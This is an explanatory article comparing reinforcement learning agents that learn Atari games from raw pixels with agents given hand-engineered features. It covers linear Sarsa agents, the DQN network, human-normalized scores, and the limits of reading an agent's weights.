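# Learning from raw pixels versus hand-engineered features in reinforcement learning: convenience and understanding

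## What is the choice between raw pixels and designed features?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Researchers often study it on video games because the score serves as the reward and the games are easy to replay. Before training starts, someone has to choose the program's input. A person who knows the game can list a few quantities that matter, such as the position of the ball. Alternatively, the program can receive the screen image, as a human player does, and learn during training what matters in it.

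Learning from raw pixels saves a lot of design work and lets one program learn many games. It also tends to produce an agent whose reasons for acting are hard to understand.

### The basic terms, in Pong

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other one misses. The *agent* is the program that moves one of the paddles. At each step it receives an *observation*, such as the current screen, and chooses an *action*: up, down or stay. The *reward* is the resulting change in score: +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses, and 0 on nearly every other step. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. For example, "move towards the ball" is a reasonably good policy.

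Reward in Pong comes late: a good shot earns its point only after the ball has crossed the screen. So the agent maximizes the *discounted return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point.

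The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in situation s. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) define its optimal version as the highest expected return any policy could achieve after that action. An agent with good estimates of Q needs only to compute Q for up, down and stay, and take the action with the largest value. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q. The one most often used in recent comparisons is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

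One screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, and the right move depends on both. Mnih and colleagues therefore treat the whole history of screens and actions as the situation, but in practice they give their agent only the last four frames.

### Two inputs for one game

An Atari 2600 screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and each pixel takes one of 128 colours (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment*). That makes 33,600 pixels, or about 235,000 bits, most of them background. A designer might instead represent Pong with six numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the two components of its velocity, and the vertical positions of the two paddles. Bellemare and colleagues found a similar number, five or six input features, in other researchers' versions of Pong.

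Whoever writes the six-number list has to know the game, decide what matters and write code that finds the ball in every frame, all before training starts. They then have to repeat most of this work for the next game. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) gives a rare figure for the labour. A master's student took about three days to implement agents that take objects as input, and about two more weeks to train them, debug them and collect results. The three days probably understate the full design time, because the student used OCAtari, a library that already extracts the objects from Atari games. The two weeks include work that a pixel agent would also need.

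With the screen as input, that work happens during training. A neural network starts with random settings and no representation of a ball, and it must learn from the score alone that a few bright pixels matter more than the thousands around them. This takes practice and computing time, but nobody has to describe the game. Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes a later version of the same system, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 games with one architecture and one group of settings. Its only inputs were the pixels, the available actions and the score.

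The short list can leave out something its writer did not know about. In the real Atari Pong, Bellemare and colleagues found that the paddle moves only on every other frame and that fully predicting its movement requires the last 18 actions. The six numbers include none of this. The screen has the opposite problem, because it includes everything visible, including the digits of the score, and the network may come to rely on any of it.

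### Features, and who defines them

A *feature* is a quantity that the agent computes from the observation and uses to choose an action or predict reward. It is *hand-engineered* if a person defined it before training. The height of the ball and "there is some green in the top left corner" can both be hand-engineered features, so a feature defined by a person does not necessarily have a useful meaning. An *object-level* feature is easier to understand because it names a thing in the game and gives its position, speed or type.

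Write the features of situation s as a list of numbers, φ(s). The simplest way to get from features to values is a *linear value function*, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Each action has its own weights w, and learning only sets these weights. Take a Pong agent with a single feature, the height of the ball minus the height of its own paddle, in pixels. Suppose it learns a weight of 0.01 for "up" and −0.01 for "down". When the ball is 20 pixels above the paddle, up has a value of 0.2 and down has a value of −0.2, so the agent moves the paddle up. With only two weights, anyone can check the entire policy by hand.

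A weighted sum cannot multiply or divide one feature by another. A good player wants to know where the ball will cross the paddle's line. Ignoring bounces, this is the ball's height plus its vertical velocity times the remaining horizontal distance divided by its horizontal velocity. No choice of weights on the original six numbers produces this quantity, so a person has to work it out and add it as a seventh feature. This is why Mnih and colleagues remark that systems of this kind depend heavily on the quality of their features.

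A *neural network* is a function that computes its own φ. It passes the input through several layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in every layer. In the 2013 DQN, the earlier layers compute 256 numbers from the pixels, and the last step is still a linear function of those numbers. The final step of a pixel agent can therefore be just as simple as that of the envelope agent, but there is no description of what the 256 numbers stand for.

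*End-to-end learning* means that one training signal adjusts every stage from raw input to action, with no hand-written stage in between. Learned features alone do not make a system end-to-end. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier work that first trained a network to compress camera images into a short code and only then applied reinforcement learning to the code, so reward had no influence on the features. End-to-end training may let the network form the features that best separate good actions from bad ones, whereas a compressor uses its capacity on whatever fills the picture, and a small ball fills very little of it. Even DQN's input is not quite raw, because its designers shrank the screen and removed its colour first. But they did so identically for every game, and those steps do not pick out any object.

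It is common to combine designed features with learned ones. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) feed the type, position and velocity of each object to neural networks, which form further features from these readable inputs. The input and the function that processes it are separate choices, and it is easy to blame pixels when the network is what makes an agent hard to understand.

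### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from one test bed, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). This free software runs Atari 2600 games on an ordinary computer and turns each into a reinforcement learning problem. A learning program sends ALE one of 18 joystick actions and gets back a screen, a reward and a signal when the game is over.

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment to measure general competence. They wanted varied tasks that resembled problems an agent might face in practice and that were designed by someone other than the researcher, who might shape a task to suit the method. Commercial games made for human players fit these criteria well. Under their protocol, researchers tune a method on five games and then test it on fifty others, which favours methods that need no knowledge of the particular game. A researcher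 could perhaps design features for one game in an afternoon, but would need a general procedure to produce them for fifty unseen games.

The ALE is still the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning, according to *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). It provides the screen in colour, the screen in grey, or the 128 bytes of the console's memory, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, but it doesn't provide a list of objects. The memory holds the state of the game, but its bytes are unlabelled, so someone has to work out which of them represent the ball. OCAtari does this for many games. JAXtari, a rewrite of more than 45 games, avoids the problem by producing object lists and pixels from the same underlying state, which lets researchers compare the two inputs directly.

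### Comparing scores across games

A score of 200 is superb in Breakout and worthless in Asterix. To average over games, researchers convert each result into a *human-normalized score*:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard references, which for Pong are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. The pixel-trained PPO agent of Derstroff and colleagues averages 17 points there, so its normalized score is (17 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 37.7 / 35.3, or about 1.07. The same calculation for eight of their games gives very uneven results:

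| Game | Random | Human | Pixel PPO | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,644 | 0.21 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 2,800 | 0.31 |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 578 | 0.33 |
| Gopher | 257.6 | 2,412.5 | 1,149 | 0.41 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 3,907 | 0.54 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 17 | 1.07 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 205 | 7.06 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 92 | 7.66 |

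The agent falls well short of the human on five of the eight games, although the mean of 2.20 in the last column makes it look twice as good as a person. The high mean comes mostly from Breakout and Boxing, which *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) identifies, along with Krull, as easy games that inflate the mean.

The usual remedy is the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. In the table, this leaves Amidar, Gopher, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, with an IQM of 0.59. In practice, researchers pool the separate training runs of every game instead of using one average per game. Derstroff and colleagues report 0.69 for this agent over all thirteen of their games. The median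 would also resist outliers, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

Agarwal and colleagues also worried that luck affects reported scores. Five runs on each of fifty-odd games can take more than 1,000 days of processor time, so most papers report between three and ten runs. In their case study, one method's expected median score differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over another method. They ask for an interval around every aggregate score, and small gaps between agents deserve suspicion without one.

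Papers also differ on who the "human" in the formula is. Kumaran and Hassabis describe a professional games tester, while Agarwal and colleagues refer to an average human. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, who scored 620 at Asterix against the professional's 8,503. An agent that scores 860 beats the beginner but has a normalized score of about 0.08 against the professional. People also bring knowledge from outside the game, and they do not always play for points.

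### What it would mean to understand an agent

A score does not show how the agent earned it. Delfosse and colleagues argue that high Atari scores often rest on *shortcuts*, cues that predict reward in training but are not what the task is about. People who say they do or do not understand an agent may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

If an agent is linear and its features are named, its choice of a single action, such as moving the paddle up, can be explained exactly. The value of each action is a sum, so one can see which term made the difference. The last layer of a pixel-trained network can be broken down the same way, but its terms have no names, and explaining them means tracing back through all the layers below.

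Predicting what the agent will do in new situations is harder, for example if the opponent's paddle becomes invisible or the whole picture shifts a few pixels to the left. Someone who has watched the agent for a long time can predict its behaviour in familiar positions fairly well without understanding how it works. Predicting its behaviour in unfamiliar positions requires knowing which cues the policy depends on, and an explanation of one past move may not reveal them.

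The most ambitious aim is a general lesson about the task that a person could tell another player or apply to another game. Kumaran and Hassabis give a good example from Breakout, where DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from there. Anyone can use that advice, but a spectator can learn it by watching the game, without looking at the network's weights.

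Readable features do not guarantee insight into the game either. A linear Pong agent might put its largest weight on the height of the opponent's paddle. Its designer could explain each move and foresee trouble if that paddle disappeared. But "watch the other paddle" would teach us very little about Pong, because it may hold only for the one computer opponent the agent has played.

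## What did engineers build by hand for Atari games, and what could be read from it?

Before DQN, most successful agents that learned from images combined hand-made features with a linear value function or policy, according to Mnih and colleagues. For Atari, this work began with Naddaf's master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games* (2010). Naddaf wanted to build one agent that could learn any game, which ruled out features such as the height of the ball, because most games have no ball. Naddaf could rely only on facts about Atari games in general, for example that important objects tend to have distinct colours and be larger than a few pixels.

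### Features that work on any Atari screen

The simplest feature set, Basic, records which colours appear where. A program first removes the background, which it finds by taking the most frequent colour at each pixel over 18,000 sample screens. It then divides the screen into 16 columns and 14 rows of tiles, each 10 pixels wide and 15 high, and checks every tile for each of the 128 colours. This gives 16 × 14 × 128 = 28,672 yes-or-no features. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016) describes one such feature as "there is a red pixel within this region".

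Basic misses small movements, because a ball can move several pixels without leaving its tile. It also uses a single screen, so in Naddaf's Space Invaders example it cannot distinguish the player's shot going up from an alien's shot going down. And a weighted sum of single tiles cannot represent that two objects are close together. In Asterix, the player's green character needs to reach red objects, and the value of a red object depends on where the green character is.

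BASS (Basic Abstraction of the ScreenShots) adds a feature for every pair of tile-and-colour features, which is on when both are on. With 128 colours there would be 822 million pairs, so BASS uses only eight colours. That leaves 1,792 single features and 3,211,264 pairs, according to Talvitie and Bowling's *Pairwise Relative Offset Features for Atari 2600 Games*. The smaller palette can give different objects the same colour. Naddaf's BASS agent beat both random play and the best single action in 65% of the games whose important objects keep distinct colours, but in only 20% of the others. Each pair is also tied to two particular tiles, so what the agent learns about a green object beside a red one has to be learned again when the objects are one tile further along. Liang and colleagues later removed this limitation in a feature set called Blob-PROST.

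Neither set shows which object the player controls. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling added this information in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (2012). They counted a pixel as *contingent* if at least two actions would give it different colours on the next screen. The emulator can save and restore a game, so a program can try every action from the same moment and compare the results. They used many such comparisons to train a predictor that finds contingent regions from the colours alone, and used the predictor to track the player's character. They then recorded the character's position on a 10 by 10 grid and combined each grid cell with every Basic feature, which gave 2,867,200 features. One might mean "the player is here and there is a red pixel there".

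The extended features did significantly better than Basic on 17 of 46 test games and worse on 7. They rarely helped in side-scrolling and first-person games, where the player's actions move much of the screen and the largest contingent region is not the character. The method also needed a recording of a person playing each game for at least two minutes.

DISCO (Detecting Instances of Classes of Objects) comes closest to the list of positions and velocities that a designer might write for Pong. Before training, it removes the background, groups neighbouring foreground pixels into blobs and follows each blob to the next screen. It puts two shapes in the same class if they are close together and look alike on successive screens. It then drops rare classes and merges similar ones until at most ten remain. During play, it finds the members of each class and computes their positions, and the relative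 position and velocity of every pair of objects from different classes. It turns these numbers into features by dividing their ranges into overlapping cells.

Naddaf's program, DISCO, often produced wrong classes. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road full of cars, it split the cars into two classes and created another that matched nothing meaningful in the game. In Seaquest, Bellemare and colleagues report, it correctly grouped the different fish but added a life icon and the oxygen bar to them.

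The last set, LSH (locality-sensitive hashing), compares the screen with 2,000 random patterns and turns each comparison into one of 50 codes, so exactly 2,000 of its 100,000 features are on at any time. None of these features is designed to detect anything in particular on the screen. Similar screens tend to share many codes, so the agent can apply what it learned on one screen to others that look like it.

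### How a linear learner sets the weights

All these agents used a linear value function and learned its weights w with an algorithm called Sarsa(λ). In the experiments of Bellemare and colleagues, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r, arrives in situation s′ and chooses its next action a′. It then computes an error:

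δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of a, made one step later with a little more information. If the old estimate was 0.20 and the next estimate is 0.30, with no point scored in between, then δ is about 0.10 and the old estimate was too low.

The algorithm must then decide which weights to change. It keeps a number called an *eligibility trace*, e, for each feature and action. With yes-or-no features, each step does the following:

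e ← γλe, then e = 1 for every feature that is on, for the action taken

w ← w + αδe

A trace starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor γλ at every step. For Basic and BASS, Bellemare and colleagues used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.9, so a feature last active ten steps ago has a trace of about 0.35 and receives about a third of the full adjustment. Traces therefore give some of the credit for a point to the situations that led up to it.

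The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and it is hard to find one value that works well for every game. Naddaf also built an agent that read the console's memory instead of the screen. It did best with α = 0.3 in Asterix and α = 0.00001 in Freeway, and with α = 0.3 it learned nothing in Freeway.

### What the agents scored

Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 games and averaged the results of 30 runs. The contingency scores in the table, which Liang and colleagues list for comparison, come from agents trained for twice as many games. "Fixed action" is the better of two policies that involve no learning. One always takes the same action, and the other takes it 95% of the time and acts randomly otherwise.

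| Game | Random | Fixed action | Basic | BASS | DISCO | LSH | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.9 | −20.8 | −19.2 | −19.0 | −19.6 | −19.9 | −17.4 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 451 | 579 | 665 | 422 | 509 | 723 |
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 862 | 860 | 755 | 987 | 1,332 |

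Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of −19 means the agent won about two points. BASS has a human-normalized score of about 0.05 in Pong and 0.12 in Breakout. In Freeway, no learning agent did as well as simply walking forward. Still, in 40 of 55 games at least one learning agent beat all the policies without learning, so these features helped somewhat in most games.

DISCO, the feature set meant to represent objects, did worst. BASS was significantly better than DISCO in 48 games and worse in 5, and even LSH, which uses random patterns, beat DISCO in 33 games and lost in 17. DISCO did poorly because its object detection was unreliable, so these results don't show that objects are a bad input.

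### Reading three weights, and misreading them

An invented example shows what a person can learn from weights under the best conditions. Take a Pong agent with three object-level features, where upward counts as positive:

- the ball gap, which is the height of the ball minus the height of the agent's paddle, in pixels
- the ball's vertical velocity, in pixels per step
- the opponent gap, which is the height of the opponent's paddle minus the height of the agent's paddle, in pixels

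The agent's choice between up and down depends only on the difference between their values, so the table gives the weight for up minus the weight for down. The ball is 20 pixels above the agent's paddle and falling.

| Feature | Weight | Value now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball gap | 0.008 | 20 | 0.160 |
| Ball velocity | 0.040 | −2 | −0.080 |
| Opponent gap | 0.012 | 18 | 0.216 |
| Total | | | 0.296 |

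The total is positive, so the agent moves up. Both gaps favour this, and the falling ball counts slightly against it.

Velocity's having the largest weight doesn't mean it matters most, because the weights have different units and a gap can reach 100 pixels while the velocity stays within a few pixels per step. The ratio of two weights is more informative. One pixel per step of velocity counts as much as five pixels of ball gap (0.040 / 0.008), so the agent seems to aim for where the ball will be in five steps.

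That reading is wrong if the opponent's paddle follows the ball. The two gaps are then always nearly equal, so together they act like one ball gap with a weight of 0.020, and the agent aims about two steps ahead.

If the two gaps are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects play. Here are three agents with the same sum, in a position where the ball is 20 pixels above the paddle and has no vertical velocity:

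| Ball weight | Opponent weight | Opponent level with ball | Opponent 10 pixels below agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0 | 0.40, up | 0.40, up |
| 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.40, up | 0.04, barely up |
| −0.010 | 0.030 | 0.40, up | −0.50, down |

The third agent plays exactly like the first until the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, even though its negative weight on the ball gap suggests that it avoids the ball. Scores from ordinary play are not enough to tell these agents apart, so someone has to move the opponent's paddle and watch how they respond.

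The learning rule doesn't reveal which feature causes good play either. Two features that are always equal have equal traces, so every update changes their weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they end up equal. If the designer had recorded the opponent gap in half-pixels, its values would have doubled, and so would its trace and its final weight. The doubled weight would multiply doubled values, so the opponent gap would supply four-fifths of the total instead of half, and the opponent would look four times as important as the ball only because of the units.

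Real games also have delayed feedback, which can misdirect credit. Naddaf notes that in Seaquest and Space Invaders more than 100 frames pass between the player's death and when the agent learns of it, and that some games, such as Asterix, fill the delay with an animation. The algorithm may then "blame the wrong features". Bellemare and colleagues used one decision every five frames, so 100 frames are 20 steps. A trace shrinks to about 12% in that time, so most of the initial blame for the death goes to features of the animation, which did not cause it.

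A single weight can also average two opposite effects. In Seaquest, the submarine should stay underwater until it has rescued five swimmers, then surface at once to collect a large score. One weight on "submarine at the surface" cannot be negative before the fifth rescue and positive after it. Naddaf's remedy is to pair the feature that shows the fifth swimmer has been rescued with every other feature, which doubles the number of features and requires someone who knows the rule.

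### Generic features and object-level features

With three features, one table is enough to expose these problems. A Basic agent that can use all 18 joystick actions has 28,672 × 18 = 516,096 weights, and a BASS agent has about 58 million. Each weight can be put into words, for instance "a red pixel in the top left tile adds 0.003 to the value of moving up". But a paddle that covers several tiles switches on several features together, and in BASS all their pairs as well. The weights are correlated in the same way as the two gaps in the example, and there are far too many to test one by one.

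Basic, BASS, the contingency features and LSH are generic, meaning that the same code computes them for every game, and they number in the thousands or millions. People engineered every step of LSH by hand, but its features are not interpretable because none of them represents anything a player would recognize. DISCO was an attempt to obtain object-level features with generic code, but its classes had no names, and naming them afterwards can mislead. For example, a large weight on the "fish" class in Seaquest might concern the oxygen bar instead.

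Even a feature clearly defined by colours may pick out the wrong object. Talvitie and Bowling tested features of the form "this colour appears so many tiles above that colour". On Pong, these did worse than any of the older screen features, although they seem ideal for that game. Talvitie and Bowling suspect that the agent confused the paddles with the digits of the score, which have the same colours. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Liang and colleagues later won at Pong with nearly the same features and different training settings.

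Object-level features avoid much of this because a person has already decided what counts as a ball or a car. In Freeway, all three generic agents in Naddaf's thesis still scored 0 after 18 million steps. An agent with features written for that game, which combined the chicken's height with each car's horizontal position, learned a very good policy in 18,000 steps. It scored 13.5 points a minute and played better than Naddaf did. The features do not account for all of the improvement, since Naddaf also tuned the learning rate for Freeway and changed the reward to −1 for every step until the chicken had crossed.

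Other early object-based Atari agents, such as one for Pitfall! and one for Frogger, also required "significant human intervention", according to Bellemare, Veness and Bowling. Even with generic features, Naddaf had to find by hand where each game keeps its score in the console's memory, but this was only one fact per game, and every agent used it.

In *Assisted Feature Engineering and Feature Learning to Build Knowledge-based Agents* (2017), Andelefski and Schiffer built agents for Space Invaders, Bowling and Private Eye with a tool that helps an expert find useful values in the console's memory. Some features were too complicated to find this way, such as whether a shield protects the player in Space Invaders. For each of these, the expert labelled about 2,000 frames to train a program to recognize the feature. The agent then learned to imitate the expert's moves from about 20,000 recorded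 frames of play per game, which is under six minutes at normal speed. OCAtari now automates much of the work of finding objects.

In Bowling, the expert could not find the remaining pins in memory. An agent given only the positions of the ball and the player scored 80. Adding two labelled features, the current target and whether the game was in a waiting period, raised the score to 209. Andelefski and Schiffer also trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, on one perfect throw. The tree had 13 nodes, used two features and scored 230. Anyone can read the whole policy, but it automates that one throw and cannot handle any other situation.

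Private Eye, an adventure game about finding and returning objects, shows how much of an agent's knowledge can come from the expert who designs its inputs. With hand-picked values such as the player's position and the item being carried, the agent averaged about 16,000 points. With two labelled features, it averaged about 96,000, close to the maximum of 101,600. One of these features was a number from one to seven that identified the current objective, and therefore where the agent should go next. The expert had already solved the hardest part of the game and encoded the solution in the input, so a reader of this agent's decision tree would mostly be reading the expert's plan.

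## How does a network make its own features from pixels and a score?

DQN uses the same error to adjust both the weights of the final sum and the features that go into it. Mnih and colleagues did not give their agent background removal, a separate channel for each colour or an object detector. The following steps describe their 2013 network.

### From the screen to four values

The input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

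The first layer is a *convolution* with 16 filters, each a block of 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights. The program lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, adds up the products plus a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. Each filter takes (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions along each side of the image, so it produces a 20 by 20 map of where its pattern occurs.

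A filter uses the same 256 weights at all 400 positions, so a pattern learned in one corner of the screen is also detected in the others. A learner using BASS had to learn about each pair of tiles separately. Each filter also covers four screens, which lets it respond to movement. If it has positive weights for a spot on the newest screen and negative weights for the same spot on an older one, its output is high when something bright has just arrived there.

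The second layer has 32 filters. Each covers 4 by 4 positions on all 16 maps and moves two positions at a time, which gives (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9 positions along each side. Each result depends on a 20 by 20 patch of the input, about a quarter of the screen's width, so it can combine a ball with a nearby paddle. Each of the 256 hidden units then computes its own weighted sum of all the second layer's results, and negative sums again become 0. The resulting 256 values are the features, and the output layer computes one weighted sum of them for each action.

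The number of parameters follows from these sizes. The "+ 1" is the constant that each filter or unit adds.

| Layer | Numbers it produces | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 20 × 20 × 16 = 6,400 | 16 × (8 × 8 × 4 + 1) = 4,112 |
| Second convolution | 9 × 9 × 32 = 2,592 | 32 × (4 × 4 × 16 + 1) = 8,224 |
| Hidden units | 256 | 256 × (2,592 + 1) = 663,808 |
| Output, four actions | 4 | 4 × (256 + 1) = 1,028 |
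| Total | | 677,172 |

With all 18 joystick actions, the network has 680,770 parameters. A linear agent has 516,096 weights with Basic features and 58 million with BASS features, so size does not explain why the network is harder to understand. Every weight in the Basic agent belongs to a feature that someone can describe in words, whereas 98% of the network's parameters connect one unnamed quantity to another.

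### One update, with numbers

Training starts from random parameters, so the first values are meaningless. The agent improves them by comparing each estimate with a slightly better one, as Sarsa does. DQN uses a close relative called *Q-learning*, whose target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the next situation. Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best one. The target comes from the Bellman equation, which holds exactly for the optimal values: what an action is worth equals the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action afterwards. If the game has ended, the target is just r.

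Suppose the ball hits a brick in Breakout and earns a reward of 1. The network's estimate for the action was 2.5, and its best value for the next screen is 2.0. With γ = 0.99:

y = 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98

error = 2.98 − 2.5 = 0.48

loss = 0.48² ≈ 0.23

The estimate was too low, and training changes every parameter θ a little in the direction that would have raised it:

θ ← θ + α × 0.48 × ∂Q/∂θ

The last factor is how much Q would change per unit change in θ, and α is the learning rate, which includes the 2 from differentiating the square. The target counts as a fixed number here, although the network produced part of it.

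The output layer's update is the linear rule from before, without the traces. If a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and its weight for the chosen action is 0.2, with α = 0.1 the weight grows by 0.1 × 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.024, to 0.224. The weights for the other actions don't change, because the agent did not try those actions and has no error for them.

A linear learner would stop here. In the network, the hidden unit's output also contributed to the low estimate, and raising it would have raised the estimate in proportion to the weight on that output. The unit therefore receives a signal of 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096, and its incoming weights change in proportion to that signal. The same calculation then runs back through the second convolution and the first, multiplying by the weights on the way, until it reaches the pixels. Units whose output was 0 pass nothing back. This procedure is called *backpropagation*.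 A first-layer weight gets one contribution from each of the 400 places where its filter was applied. Each contribution is the signal arriving there times the brightness of the pixel under the weight.

### How a ball detector could form

A very small, made-up network for Pong shows why these changes can add up to a ball detector. One of its two filters responds to a bright dot and the other to the white wall at the edge of the screen, both at a weak strength of 0.2. The network's value for a screen is a weighted sum: +0.5 times the dot filter's response in front of the agent's paddle, −0.5 times its response behind the paddle, and +0.5 times the wall filter's response.

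On screen A the ball is in front of the paddle, and the target is +1. On screen B the ball is behind the paddle and the point is lost, so the target is −1. The wall looks the same on both screens.

| | Screen A | Screen B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 | −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0 | |
| Error | +0.8 | −1.0 | |
| Push on the dot filter | 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40 | −1.0 × −0.5 = +0.50 | +0.90 |
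| Push on the wall filter | 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40 | −1.0 × 0.5 = −0.50 | −0.10 |

Both screens strengthen the dot filter, because on screen B the error and the output weight are both negative, so their product is positive. For the wall filter, the two updates nearly cancel. After thousands of such updates, the dot filter responds strongly to the ball, and the wall has little effect on the output. The dot filter grew stronger without anyone labelling the ball, because the ball's position separates good situations from bad ones.

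The network's starting weights also matter. If the signs of the two output weights for the dot were reversed, these screens would weaken the dot filter until the output weights had changed. With 16 filters and random starting values, some will probably start with the right signs.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reports how a trained agent's action values changed with the ball's position during a Pong rally. While the ball was still approaching, all actions had values of around 0.7. When the paddle had to move up to reach the ball, "up" kept its high value and "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 for a lost point.

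### What the designer no longer writes, and what training never asks for

The designer of a DQN agent doesn't have to find the background, choose which colours to keep or divide the screen into tiles. Nor does the designer have to write code that locates the ball, decide which pairs of objects matter, or add a seventh feature for the point where the ball will cross the paddle's line. The network can learn to approximate such a quantity if doing so lowers the error. A new game doesn't require any of this work either. Mnih and colleagues list the inputs they still supplied as the images, the score, the number of available actions and, where the game has one, the count of remaining lives. They also chose one network and one set of settings for all the games.

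The loss contains only rewards and action values. Features affect it through the values they add up to, so two networks that give every screen the same values have the same loss, whatever their hidden units represent. Suppose one network has a hidden unit equal to the ball's height b, with a weight of 0.01. In a second network, one unit equals b plus the number of points n on the scoreboard, with a weight of 0.01, and another equals n, with a weight of −0.01. The second network computes

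0.01 × (b + n) − 0.01 × n = 0.01 × b

which is exactly what the first one computes. A person could name the feature in the first network at a glance and would have to work to find it in the second, but training has no reason to prefer either.

The loss also does not reward detecting the ball more than detecting something that moves with it, such as the opponent's paddle in the linear example. Training may therefore produce a ball detector, a paddle detector or a mixture, and finding out which requires looking inside the trained network.

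### Replay memory and the target network

Training a network on game rewards was already an old idea in 2013. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon that way some twenty years earlier and played at a superhuman level, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a nonlinear network can *diverge*, with its values growing without limit instead of settling. Most of the field then kept to linear functions because they have better convergence guarantees, which is partly why the early Atari agents were linear.

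*Experience replay* helped DQN learn stably. After each decision, the agent stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation as one record in a memory that covers the most recent million frames. It then updates the network on 32 records drawn at random.

Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for training on random records from a large memory. First, successive screens are nearly identical, so 32 in a row contain little more information than one and all push the network in the same direction. Random records come from many different moments. Second, the agent can reuse its experience. With 32 draws per decision, a record is used in about 32 updates on average before newer ones replace it. Third, random sampling weakens a feedback loop. If the network currently gives moving left the highest value, the agent spends its time on the left and collects data mostly from there.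 A small change in the values may then send it to the right, which shifts the data too. Sampling from a large memory averages over many earlier versions of the policy and reduces these swings.

Replay also explains the choice of Q-learning over Sarsa. An old record comes from an old policy, whose next action may have been poor. Q-learning ignores that action and uses the current network's highest estimate of the next value.

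One source of instability remained, because the network computes its own targets. In the Breakout example, suppose an update raises the estimate from 2.5 to 2.548, closing a tenth of the gap to its target. The next screen looks almost the same, so its best value will probably rise too, say by the same 0.048. The new target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.048 ≈ 3.03, and the gap is still about 0.48. If the two values always rose together, the estimate would have to reach 50.5 before the gap closed. If the next value rose just 2% faster than the estimate, the gap would never close. Updates on other screens usually hold the values down, but they can't be relied on to do so.

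In 2015, Mnih and colleagues added a second copy of the network, the *target network*, used only to compute targets. Its parameters stay fixed for a set number of updates and are then replaced with the main network's current parameters. In the example, the target now remains at 2.98 and the gap shrinks to 0.43 after one update. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes each period between copies as one round of an ordinary fitting problem with fixed targets. When Mnih and colleagues switched off replay or the target network, scores fell.

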